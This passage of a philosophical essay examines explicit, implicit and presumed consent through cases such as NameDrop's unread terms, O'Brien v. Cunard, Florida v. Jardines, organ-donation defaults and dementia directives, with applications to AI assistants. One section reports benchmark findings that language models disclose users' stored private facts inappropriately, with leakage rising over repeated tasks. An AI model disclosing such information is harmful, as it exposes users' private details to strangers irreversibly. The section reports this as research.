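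The reasoning is about evidence, so it is compatible with all three views. Someone who believes consent is a state of mind can still want the law to require a sign of it, just as someone who thinks wills express people's wishes can still insist on witnesses.

Rules requiring *affirmative consent* to sex are similar. A 2014 California law required colleges to adopt a standard of "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary agreement" to receive state funding. Under that standard, silence or lack of resistance doesn't count as consent. California's criminal law defines consent as "positive cooperation in act or attitude", which doesn't require a spoken yes.

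Bolinger's conditions on signals explain the case for such rules. If not resisting counted as agreement, a woman who didn't want sex could avoid "agreeing" only by resisting, which is difficult and may be dangerous. That burden is too great for not resisting to give permission, even in a place where many people treat it as if it did. Being able to agree by staying still isn't valuable enough to justify the burden, given how easy it is to ask.

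One objection is that couples who know each other well often understand what the other wants without any deliberate signal. Renzo counts this as ideal consent when one partner has decided and the other responds to the signs. A rule requiring words would forbid many encounters that neither person regrets. The Californian definition mostly avoids this problem by accepting cooperation. Ichikawa adds that someone who welcomed what happened would be unlikely to complain to a university.

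It is harder to say what is fair to people who follow a bad convention in good faith. Bolinger discusses the legal scholar Aya Gruber's worry that courts, hoping to change a common script, would punish a few people for following it. Bolinger replies that someone has to bear the burden of innocent mistakes, and that leaving it with victims is unfair to them. This reply is a better argument for compensation than for prison, and Bolinger does not propose criminal punishment for such mistakes.

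Ichikawa doubts that "clear" and "enthusiastic" belong in the definition of consent. Sex with someone who agrees reluctantly may be wrong, but not every sexual wrong is sex without consent. A law that treats reluctant sex as nonconsensual may misdescribe what happened to people who did agree.

These objections are much weaker when the consent is for an AI system to use someone's money or data. The system doesn't risk prison if it misreads a signal, and asking first rarely spoils the interaction. The main drawback of asking is that frequent approval prompts soon use up people's attention.

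### Terms that nobody reads

People already give explicit consent without reading what they agree to when they join a website. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 American undergraduates to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could read the privacy policy or skip it with a "quick join" option, and 74 percent skipped it.

Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about 30 minutes to read. The median was 14 seconds, enough for an average reader to read about 60 words. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which should have taken 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. In the end, 97 percent accepted the policy and 93 percent accepted the terms.

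The terms contained two trap clauses. One allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and with the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service. The other, which Sovern quotes on a consumer-law blog, assigned the user's first-born child to the company and, for users without children, remained enforceable until 2050. 98 percent of the students missed these clauses. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar 2016) quotes one student's explanation that it was a "hassle" to deal with boring pages about privacy when the site offered something more interesting.

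Students might be unusually careless, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment in 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over and published the results in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022).

| | Students | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the policy, if opened | 73 seconds | about 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
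| Accepted the policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |

This time the policy allowed NameDrop to turn on the user's camera and microphone at any time, and the terms required a kidney or another "redundant organ" as payment. The older adults refused the terms more often than the students had. The organ requirement may have led some of them to refuse, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

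Participants in the second experiment believed they were testing a site before its launch, and the researchers had told them they could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than someone handing over real data for years. But people seem to read even less outside the laboratory. The later paper cites a study that tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites in 2007 and found that fewer than 0.2 percent opened the terms.

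Design accounts for some of this. In another experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80 percent of the people who saw only a link to a policy ignored it, while those who saw its 451 words on the screen spent nearly a minute on them. In an article for ProMarket, Obar argues that companies share the blame because the usual sign-up screen helps people skip quickly past the terms.

NameDrop's users didn't agree to give up a child or a kidney, even though they deliberately clicked "I agree", which is a clear affirmative act. None of them meant to, so they didn't consent on the mental-state or mixed view. The behavioural view doesn't help the company either, at least with Bolinger's limits, because a company that knows hardly anyone reads its terms has strong evidence that users don't mean to accept a clause like that. The users probably did permit NameDrop to store their profiles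 and show them to other members, even if most hadn't read that part, because anyone who joins a social network expects this.

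## Implicit permission inferred from conduct and social norms

Much everyday permission, such as permission to store a NameDrop profile, rests on shared expectations. A man who sits in a barber's chair and asks for a trim implicitly permits the barber to tilt his head and hold a blade near his ear.

Sweeney calls permission inferred from conduct and social norms "implicit" and gives two examples. One relies on the norm against noise late at night. The other is an unconscious person, who gives no sign at all and so raises a separate problem. Sweeney doesn't explain how a norm turns conduct into consent, and an AI system can't apply such norms without knowing this.

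### How conduct comes to mean yes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as social rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in a situation, including how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk. Some norms also settle what a piece of behaviour means. In the barber's shop, the inference goes roughly like this:

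1. Among the people concerned, sitting down in a barber's chair counts as agreeing to a haircut and to the handling that a haircut requires.
2. The man knows this, and knows that he is in a barber's shop.
3. He sits down, although he could easily have stayed away.
4. He says and does nothing to cancel the usual meaning.
5. So the barber may fairly take him to have agreed.

Any of the first four steps can fail. The second fails if the man thinks the shop is a waiting room, and the fourth fails if he says he only needs to sit because he feels faint. The inferred permission also covers only what the norm covers, so the barber may wet the man's hair but not shave off his beard.

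The third step matters because conduct is weak evidence of permission if unwilling people often behave the same way. Suppose that half of a group are willing to permit something, and that 95 percent of the willing and 5 percent of the unwilling behave in a certain way. Someone who behaves that way is then 95 percent likely to be willing. But if behaving differently becomes so hard that 90 percent of the unwilling go along as well, that likelihood falls to 51 percent, and the behaviour is almost no evidence of willingness.

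### The raised arm

Mary O'Brien, a young Irishwoman, emigrated to Boston in the cheapest class of a Cunard steamship. Immigrants needed a certificate showing protection against smallpox to land there without delay. Notices in several languages around the ship said that its surgeon would vaccinate anyone who needed it. About 200 women lined up below deck. The surgeon looked at each arm, passed the women who had a vaccination mark and vaccinated the others. O'Brien told him that an earlier vaccination had left no mark, and he replied that he would vaccinate her again. She held up her arm, took the certificate and used it at the port. She later sued Cunard for assault.

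In *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co., Ltd* (1891), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts ruled against the plaintiff. It held that if her behaviour indicated consent, the surgeon had acted lawfully "whatever her unexpressed feelings may have been". He could go only by what she did, and nothing in her conduct showed him that she was unwilling.

The facts support the inference less well than the court thought. At the second step, the judges said the notices gave the surgeon a right to presume that the women understood what was happening. But O'Brien may have understood less than he could reasonably believe she did. At the fourth step, her remark about the earlier vaccination might have been an objection or just an explanation for the missing mark, and the surgeon could have asked her which it was.

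The third step involves two different burdens of refusing. O'Brien would have faced quarantine or vaccination by the port's own doctor, which may have given her a reason to agree. If the port's rule was legitimate, that pressure doesn't make her consent invalid. But she would also have had to contradict a ship's doctor in front of 200 waiting women. This second burden weakens the inference that she agreed, since a woman who would have said no to a plain question might still have held up her arm.

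The law professor Richard Bourne (1992), in *A "Traditionalist's" Approach to Teaching O'Brien and to Ideology in the Classroom*, thinks the court probably had the right rule but applied it badly. He describes the setting as coercive and suspects that the judges gave less weight to the dignity of a poor foreigner, perhaps because they associated immigrants with disease. The company's own brief supports his criticism. In it, the company argued that the women had complied voluntarily whether the crew had "directed or merely requested" them to line up. But if the crew gave an order, unwilling women would have lined up too, so lining up showed only that the women obeyed.

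Asking each woman "Do you want this?" would have taken the surgeon about five seconds, or about 17 minutes for all 200. Treating a raised arm as consent would be even less excusable for a machine giving vaccinations today.

### The path to the front door

In 2006, Florida police received an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. A detective took a drug-sniffing dog onto his front porch, where it sat down at the door to signal that it smelled drugs. The police used this signal to get a search warrant. Whether they had already carried out a search on the porch depended on whether Jardines had implicitly permitted them to be there.

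In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a five-judge majority of the US Supreme Court, which held that a homeowner had not implicitly permitted police to search his porch with a drug-sniffing dog. By custom, a knocker on a front door invites visitors to come up the path, knock, wait briefly and leave if nobody asks them to stay. People, including children selling biscuits, can follow this custom without legal advice. But the invitation covers only a particular area and purpose, so having a knocker does not imply permission for a forensic search.

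The other four judges described the same custom differently. Justice Samuel Alito (2013) wrote in dissent that a visitor must keep to the usual path, avoid the middle of the night and not linger. The detective had met these conditions, and the visit took a minute or two. Alito rejected the limit on a visitor's purpose because everyone agreed that police officers may knock on a door in the hope of gathering evidence.

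All nine judges presumably knew the custom of approaching a front door, but they split five to four on what it allows. Familiarity with the custom may therefore not settle what an AI system is permitted to do. Suppose a delivery robot brings a parcel to the door and films through the windows while it waits. On Scalia's reading, the custom that lets the robot deliver the parcel doesn't let it film. The answer is less clear on Alito's reading. He thought that people can't object to what a visitor sees from a lawful place, but he distinguished a dog's nose from sensing devices that the public doesn't generally use.

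It seems right to limit implied consent by purpose, since people tolerate callers for a reason. Alito's worry remains that a householder can't see what a visitor intends. But a robot that sweeps the windows with a camera makes its purpose visible, and its owner knows the purpose in any case.

The case also shows how little a householder needs to do for visitors to have implicit permission. Jardines may never have thought about his path or his door, and he certainly didn't want the police there. By custom, strangers may approach until the occupant puts up a notice forbidding it, so it is odd to say that he *agreed* to their visits.

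### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

John Locke used implicit consent to justify government. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that people have a duty to obey a government only if they have consented to it. Hardly anyone has done so in words, but Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, travels on its highways, or is even within its territory has consented tacitly. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent meaningless. As the computer scientist Munindar Singh summarises her point in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), people who don't consent are subject to the same laws as people who do.

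The Scottish philosopher David Hume had attacked the idea in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748), objecting to two steps in the inference. First, people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most believe that they owe allegiance by birth, so they don't know of any norm that makes staying at home a way of agreeing. Second, they can't easily do otherwise. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is not free to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. It would be absurd to say that this man accepts the captain's authority by staying on board.

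Hume allowed one fairly good case of tacit consent, the foreigner who settles in a country already knowing about its ruler and laws. Unlike the peasant, he knows what settling there involves and could have stayed at home.

The American philosopher A. John Simmons turned these doubts into a test. In an example that *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* recounts, a company chairman announces that the next board meeting will take place on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have consented, even though they did nothing. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, holds that silence has this effect only under certain conditions:

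- The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
- She has a definite and reasonable time in which to object, and knows how to do it.
- She can tell when that time is over.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting won't have extremely bad consequences for her.

The board members meet all five conditions, while people who merely live in a country meet almost none. Simmons thinks Athens, as Socrates describes it, came closer to meeting them. The city told Athenians when they reached adulthood that they could leave with their property if they disliked its laws, so they at least faced a choice.

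Simmons also thinks that Locke confused signs of consent with acts that only *imply* consent. A *sign of consent* is an act that counts, by convention, as expressing an intention to consent. Simmons distinguishes three ways an act can imply consent. It may show that a person would have agreed if asked. It may make sense only if the person is ready to agree, as when a man argues at length that only an idiot would refuse. Or it may bind the person as if he had agreed, as joining a baseball game may bind a player to accept the umpire's decisions. In the last case, Simmons thinks that any obligation comes from fairness or gratitude.

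An AI system could easily confuse these too. A man's habit of approving taxis implies that he would approve another, but it isn't a sign that he has approved it. If a woman's neighbour has borrowed her bicycle all summer, fairness may require him to lend her his ladder, but her assistant still has to ask him before taking it.

Joseph Raz thought that Simmons demanded too much by requiring an intention to consent. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* reports his example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must keep its rules. A visitor reads the notice and goes in to enjoy the park, without thinking about taking on obligations. For Raz, it is enough that people believe their act will change what others may or must do, that it will have this effect because they believe it will, and that observers will understand it that way. Raz's view seems closer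 to how people treat the man in the barber's chair, who is thinking about his hair and not about waiving a claim. It also suits an AI system better, because the system can more easily check whether someone read a notice than find out what she intended.

Other philosophers have tried to defend tacit consent in politics. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, interprets Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent. Cíbik's definition has an obvious problem in countries that imprison dissenters, because people there may stay silent out of fear. Davis's presumption would be a good rule for an AI assistant, provided that a single "no", or even a puzzled look, is enough to rebut it.

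### Norms as signs and norms as rules

In Sweeney's example of noise at night, a woman asleep at two in the morning has given no sign about whether her upstairs neighbour may play the drums. He has to keep quiet because she has a claim to some peace at night and hasn't waived it. He can tell from the norm how far her claim extends. The norm would apply even if she were awake and liked drumming.

So a norm can make conduct a sign of consent, or it can permit or forbid an act regardless of what anyone has agreed to. The difference is clear when the person affected says plainly what she wants.

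| Norm | If she says no | If she says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Holding out an arm to a vaccinator counts as agreeing | The vaccinator has no permission | Her permission is explicit |
| Strangers may walk up to a front door | They must stay away from hers | They may come, as before |
| People must not make loud noise late at night | The noise remains forbidden | She waives her own claim, but the other neighbours keep theirs |
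| Builders may drill during the day | They may still drill | They may drill, as before |

The first norm is a sign and the last two are rules. The front-door custom falls between them because the householder can cancel it, unlike the builders' rule, but visitors don't infer his wishes from anything he has done.

A system that mistook rules for signs of permission would make errors in both directions. Suppose a nurse who works nights lives next to a building site. If the system treats the rule allowing daytime drilling as her implicit permission, it will record that she agreed to the noise when she never did. When she complains, it will conclude that the builders must stop because they no longer have her permission, even though they didn't need it.

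The error is worse when the norm protects someone. If the norm of quiet is only evidence that people don't want noise, other evidence can outweigh it. The upstairs neighbour's assistant might notice that the woman below is usually awake at two in the morning and often plays loud music herself, and decide that she wouldn't mind the drums. But she has a claim to quiet until she gives it up, and the assistant can't give it up for her by predicting what she would mind.

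Some rules hold even when everyone concerned has agreed. According to Simmons, Locke thought that a man could consent to a tyrant's rule but that his consent would not bind him, because nobody has the right to give away absolute power over his own life. A system that looked only for signs of agreement would miss such limits.

Lawmakers sometimes describe a rule they have imposed as something people have agreed to. Every American state has a law that treats licensed drivers as having given "implied consent" to alcohol tests. The law would still apply to a driver who wrote to the governor before each journey to say that he did not consent, so it does not depend on his consent. It may well be a good law, but the case for it rests on road safety. The US Supreme Court seems to have been somewhat uneasy about this kind of consent in 2016, when it said that there must be a limit to what people agree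 to by driving on public roads. It required the police to get a warrant for blood tests, though not for breath tests.

### Strangers and bad customs

A gesture can communicate permission only when both parties know what it means. In Bulgaria, people traditionally shake their heads for yes and nod for no. A care robot trained on other norms might ask an elderly Bulgarian patient whether it may lift her, see her nod, and lift her against her will. The robot should interpret the nod according to her norms, because she is the one making the gesture.

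*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and found that societies differ in how permissive they are, both in general and about particular behaviour in particular situations. Norms have also become more permissive over time, so a system that learned them from old books and films may be out of date in every society.

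People who live in the same building can also disagree. In one flat, food on the top shelf of the fridge is for everybody. A new flatmate comes from a household where nobody touches anyone else's food, and he puts his cheese on the top shelf because there is room. Under the flat's norm, this counts as offering it to the others, but he hasn't agreed to share it because he doesn't know the norm. His flatmates may not be to blame if they eat it, but a kitchen robot that knows he moved in yesterday should ask him first.

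A norm can be widely known and still be a bad basis for inferring consent. In many countries, the law long treated marriage as a woman's consent to sex with her husband for as long as the marriage lasted, so he could not be guilty of raping her. England's highest court abandoned this doctrine only in 1991. The custom counted one yes as covering every later occasion and left the wife no way to refuse, which removed the control over her own body that consent is supposed to give her. This is true even though the usual steps for inferring consent may seem to hold, since brides knew the custom and some of them could have stayed single. A sign of consent to something so serious has to leave the person able to refuse at the time. Canada's Supreme Court went further in *R v Ewanchuk* (1999) and held that implied consent is no defence to sexual assault.

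New customs can have a milder form of the same fault. Suppose an AI assistant joins a staff meeting and announces that it is recording, and that everyone who stays agrees to this. The staff know what staying means, but a junior employee can hardly walk out of a meeting that her manager has called, and if she objects aloud, she has to do it in front of him. By Simmons's conditions, her silence counts for very little as consent. The assistant could instead let each person switch off the recording anonymously, so that silence would be some evidence of agreement.

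### When the default does the work

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. The European court objected to pre-ticked boxes because nobody can tell whether a person who leaves one ticked agreed or just didn't notice it. Research on organ donation shows how large this problem can be.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and 42 percent agreed to donate. A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and 82 percent remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent chose to donate. Participants could change the default with a click, so effort alone can hardly explain the gap between 42 and 82 percent.

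The third group suggests that about four people in five were willing. If so, the opt-out default was right about most of its group only because most people were already willing. In the opt-in group, 58 percent did not become donors, although only 21 percent of the third group refused when they had to choose. Many people who did nothing would apparently have said yes.

Real countries differ even more. Johnson and Goldstein reported that 12 percent of Germans had agreed to donate organs under an opt-in law, while 99.98 percent of Austrians counted as donors under an opt-out law. Suppose one Austrian in ten would have said no if asked. Since only 0.02 percent opted out, at least 499 of every 500 objectors did nothing. Unwilling Austrians were then almost as likely to stay silent as willing ones, so silence was almost no evidence of what an Austrian wanted.

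Later research casts doubt on how much defaults achieve. Johnson and Goldstein themselves estimated that actual donations were only about 16 percent higher in opt-out countries. *Comparison of Organ Donation and Transplantation Rates Between Opt-Out and Opt-In Systems* (Arshad et al., 2019) compared 35 countries and found 20.3 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 15.4 under opt-in, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Opt-Out Defaults Do Not Increase Organ Donation Rates* (Dallacker et al., 2024) followed five countries that had switched to opt-out and found that the switch did not increase donation rates. One likely reason is that many opt-out countries still let families refuse, and doctors and relatives apparently don't treat a dead person's silence as a decision.

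A default can also change what an act means to people. *The Meaning of Default Options for Potential Organ Donors* (Davidai et al., 2012) found that people under an opt-in policy saw donation as a great sacrifice, comparable to leaving half their wealth to charity, while people under an opt-out policy saw it as more like letting someone go ahead in a queue. So the default a company sets for its AI assistant influences both how many users go along with it and how much they think they are giving up.

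Companies have a strong motive to treat users' silence as consent. Knodel and colleagues note that some have quietly changed their terms of service to let them train AI models on more of their users' data, a practice that has worried the US Federal Trade Commission. A user who keeps sending messages after such a change hasn't met even the first of Simmons's conditions, because she doesn't know there is anything to object to.

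Sweeney's "implicit" could be replaced with a fuller condition. A person implicitly permits an act if:

- she does something that she and the recipient both know to count as agreeing to that act, or stays silent in a situation that meets Simmons's conditions;
- she could have shown that she was unwilling without much difficulty; and
- nothing else suggests that she means something different.

This condition lets us infer consent from the man in the barber's chair but not from the silent Austrian. O'Brien's case remains doubtful under the second clause because we don't know how hard it was for her to speak up. The condition is probably too strict about small courtesies between strangers. People tap a stranger on the shoulder to return a dropped glove, even though the stranger has her back turned and hasn't agreed to it. A rule that permits light, helpful contact explains why the tap is acceptable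 better than her consent does.

### What language models know about norms

A system that infers permission from conduct has to account for social norms, and early language models often didn't. Slides from the University of Washington show how two of them continued a story in which a roommate uses a blender at five in the morning. GPT-2 XL had the narrator call it "so amazing". Its successor, GPT-3, had the narrator bang on the door and demand quiet in one continuation and weep with joy in another.

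By 2025 models had become very good at predicting what people in general consider appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling et al., 2025) compared how close each model and each person came to the average human rating of appropriateness across 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5 came closer than every human participant. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 percent. But the models tended to make the same mistakes as one another, so a second model would be a poor check on the first.

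Being close to the average is also of limited use where people disagree. If half of a building's residents welcome unannounced visitors and half hate them, the average describes none of them, and the system still has to find out which group a particular resident belongs to.

Models have had more trouble with norms from different countries. *NormAd* (Rao et al., 2025) tested an earlier generation of models on about 2,600 stories about etiquette in 75 countries, asking whether the behaviour in each was socially acceptable. Even when given the relevant norm, the best models were right less than 82 percent of the time, compared with over 95 percent for people. When the models were given only the country and a general statement of its values, their accuracy fell below 60 percent, while people stayed above 90. The models also adapted better to English-speaking cultures than to those of the Global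 South. Newer models may well do better, but a high score on one population's norms may not carry over to another's.

Sharing information has its own norms. Singh recommends Helen Nissenbaum's work on *contextual integrity* over the usual practice of giving users notice and asking them to accept. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass information on depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient who tells her doctor about a rash implicitly lets him describe it to a skin specialist, but not to her employer.

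*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tested whether models keep to such norms. It gave models the stored memories of imaginary users, with more than 100 facts about each, and set them tasks such as writing to someone on the user's behalf. Some facts were appropriate to share for a given task and others were not. The worst models revealed up to 69 percent of the facts they should have withheld, and models that revealed fewer of these facts often did so by leaving out information the task needed. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40, and reached 25.1 percent when the model ran the same prompts five times.

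GPT-5 predicted social norms better than nearly everyone in the other experiment, so a model that can predict what people consider appropriate evidently won't always act on it. The rising figures matter for an assistant that works all day, because a user can't take back a fact once a stranger has read it.

These experiments mostly test norms as rules about whether an act is appropriate. None tests judgments about whether a particular person has agreed to the act through her conduct. Researchers could test this with O'Brien's queue by varying whether the crew ordered or invited the women to line up, whether the notices were in a language O'Brien could read, and whether she mentioned her earlier vaccination. A model that gave the same verdict on every version would be judging the vaccination itself and ignoring whether she consented.

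## Permission presumed for people who cannot answer

A woman with advanced dementia no longer understands what a nurse is doing when the nurse washes her, or why, so she can't give the "right mind" permission that Sweeney's definition of body integrity requires. Read literally, the definition makes it a violation of her rights to wash her, change her dressings or give her an injection for pain. The same is true of treating an unconscious man in an emergency room, who hasn't said yes, held out an arm or kept silent when he could have spoken.

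Sweeney addresses part of the problem with an example of implicit permission, in which we assume that an unconscious person wants to be kept alive unless they have "some written agreement that says differently". The assumption is sensible, but it concerns what the person wants, and they have done nothing to release anyone from a duty. Opt-out laws on organ donation, such as Austria's, also treat silence as agreement, but people covered by them could have submitted a form to object while they were alive.

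The assumption is also narrow. It covers keeping the man alive but not setting his broken wrist, and it doesn't apply to the woman with dementia, who is awake. Either the definition needs a much broader fiction about what people have agreed to, or some acts are permissible without consent.

### The emergency rule

The law takes the second course. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, sets two main conditions for treating someone without consent in an emergency. First, the doctor must need to act, or reasonably appear to need to, before anyone can get consent from the patient or someone entitled to consent for him. Second, the doctor must have no reason to believe that the patient would refuse if he could.

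English judges reached a similar result through the doctrine of necessity. In *Re F* (1990), Lord Goff said that a person may act for someone who can't be consulted if a reasonable person acting in their best interests would do the same. He applied this to lasting incapacity as well as accidents, and to everyday care such as dressing a patient and putting her to bed. So the nurse may wash the woman with dementia, even though nobody supposes she has agreed.

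The emergency rule works like the rule that lets builders drill during the day, except that a patient can opt out in advance. Georgette Malette had done so before a car accident in Ontario left her unconscious in 1979. She carried a card in her purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness who wanted no blood transfusion under any circumstances. A doctor who knew about the card gave her blood anyway, and she recovered. She sued him for battery, and in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000.

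Malette's card was a refusal, which one person can make alone, and not an "agreement" with anyone. Sweeney presumably meant to include such cards, but his wording would still leave out a patient who says "no blood" to a paramedic and then passes out. A better exception would cover any good evidence of a refusal, written or not.

The rule also permits only what can't wait. In the Canadian case *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean found fibroid tumours in the patient's womb and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. The court held him liable because he could have waited for her to wake up and decide. He would not have been liable if the rule assumed that patients want whatever is good for their health.

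### What the patient would have said

Many people would justify the emergency transfusion differently, by saying that the patient *would have* consented if she had been conscious. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares her case with two others. In the first, citizens never agreed to a government but might have agreed if they had been rational. In the second, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and shares no language with the people trying to warn him, but he would have let them hold him back if he had known the bridge's condition.

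Critics usually begin by arguing that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about hypothetical contracts, which he considered no contracts at all. On this view, the fact that someone would have agreed does not count as consent, just as a runner who would have won a race she never entered does not deserve a medal.

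Another objection grants that the patient would have said yes and asks why. Enoch sets it out as an argument, which runs as follows for the transfusion:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that she would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of certain reasons, such as wanting to live and caring about her family.
3. If A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
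4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of those reasons, and her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch replies by separating two things people value as autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over one's own affairs. *Nonalienation* is living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. He concedes that hypothetical consent can't give a patient sovereignty, since she had no say. But it can protect her from alienation, because a decision that matches her commitments leaves her with a life she can recognise as hers.

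The difference appears when two unconscious patients need blood and only one is a Jehovah's Witness. Both have the same medical reasons for a transfusion, but it would be alien to the Witness's commitments and not to the other patient's. A critic may say that these commitments alone now justify the decision, which makes the hypothetical "yes" redundant again. Enoch anticipates this objection and tries to answer it. The dispute matters little in practice, because the doctor has to find out what the patient cared about whether her hypothetical answer justifies the treatment or is only evidence of what does.

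The choice of hypothetical conditions matters more. Asking what she would have said if she had been conscious removes only the obstacle to hearing her answer, while asking what she would have said if she had been rational may replace her answer with someone else's idea of a good one. The bridge case lies in between, because it adds one fact that the man would obviously want to know, but the people holding him back are overriding a refusal he is making at that moment. An AI system that can choose the conditions freely could find a hypothetical yes to almost anything, so its hypothetical should change as little about the person as possible, and it should never record the result as consent.

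### Best interests

According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, the principles behind the law in many Western countries rank three standards for making decisions for a patient who cannot. A *surrogate*, usually a close relative, should follow the patient's advance directive if there is one. Otherwise the surrogate should use *substituted judgment*, deciding as the patient would have decided. If too little is known about what she would have wanted, the surrogate should choose whatever serves her best interests.

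*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question with a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she could, and the claim is that the answer ought to settle the matter. Someone can know the answer and still reject the claim, as many relatives seem to. In one American study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, 78 percent of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to her preferences.

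England and Wales use one standard in place of the last two. Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone acting for a person without capacity must act in her best interests and must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and the views of people who care for her. In *Aintree v. James* (2013), Lady Hale said the test should look at matters from the patient's point of view. Best interests in this sense is no longer just a doctor's opinion about health, and it depends much less on guessing a single answer that the patient never gave.

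This standard suits washing and feeding better than hypothetical consent does. If the woman with dementia was once so private that she would have refused any stranger's help, a surrogate who asks only what she would have said might leave her unwashed. Under the English test, her modesty is a reason to find her a female nurse, close the door and keep her covered. Her present distress can also matter under the test, even when it isn't a valid refusal, so if she screams when water touches her face, the nurse should try a dry cloth or come back later.

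Sweeney's definition could cover this with an exception alongside the one for self-defence. Under it, doing something to the body of a person who can't give or refuse permission would not violate her rights if the act can't wait until she can decide, serves her interests as she would see them, and doesn't go against any refusal she made while she was able to decide. The exception would need the same safeguards as any claim of necessity, because whoever relies on it is judging their own conduct.

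### Margo and her earlier self

A patient can write an advance directive so that others don't have to guess what she wants once she can no longer say. But most people never write one, and those who do often fail to foresee the decision that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* summarises a review that pooled eleven randomised trials and found that programmes promoting directives multiplied the odds of having one by about four, with a wide margin of error (1.6 to 10.4).

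Hospitals also have to find directives and act on them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes about end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 percent of the time. Directives can go out of date too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports from a review of earlier research that most patients' preferences about such care stay stable, but about 30 percent change theirs unpredictably.

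Philosophers have argued mostly about a woman called Margo, whom a medical student described in 1991. She had Alzheimer's disease and enjoyed her days. She read mystery novels without seeming to follow them, painted much the same picture over and over, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

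Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should respect the document. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole. A woman who valued her independence above everything may reasonably think that years of happy confusion would spoil the life she had made. Margo can no longer form such a view, but Dworkin held that her life is still hers and that her old view of it still counts. He also argued that autonomy is the right to shape one's life by one's own values, and that Margo's last exercise of that right stands because she now lacks the capacity to exercise it afresh.

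The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can't revise their instructions. A capable patient who refuses treatment today can hear new facts and change her mind. Dresser also doubted that most people plan their lives around critical interests, since many take each day as it comes. On some theories of personal identity, so little of Margo's earlier psychology survives that her instructions would be about somebody else. Even if she is the same person, Margo now enjoys her life and has an interest in its continuing.

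Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) questioned an assumption that both sides seem to share. Someone who can no longer survey her whole life may still *value* things, meaning that she thinks them worth caring about. A patient who takes pride in helping with research values things in this way, though Margo may not. But if a patient with dementia still has values, her present wishes have the kind of authority that Dworkin gave only to the earlier document.

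Margo's document is a refusal, which doesn't have to meet the standard that permission does. She hasn't withdrawn it, since enjoying a sandwich isn't a decision about antibiotics. These points favour Dworkin, though not decisively, because Dresser can answer that Margo also has a claim to be helped.

An advance directive that *permits* something grave is much harder to defend. In 2016, a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's who had written that she wanted euthanasia in certain circumstances. She later gave contradictory answers about whether she wanted to die. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when she stirred during the final injection, her family held her down. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that a written request can be enough in such cases.

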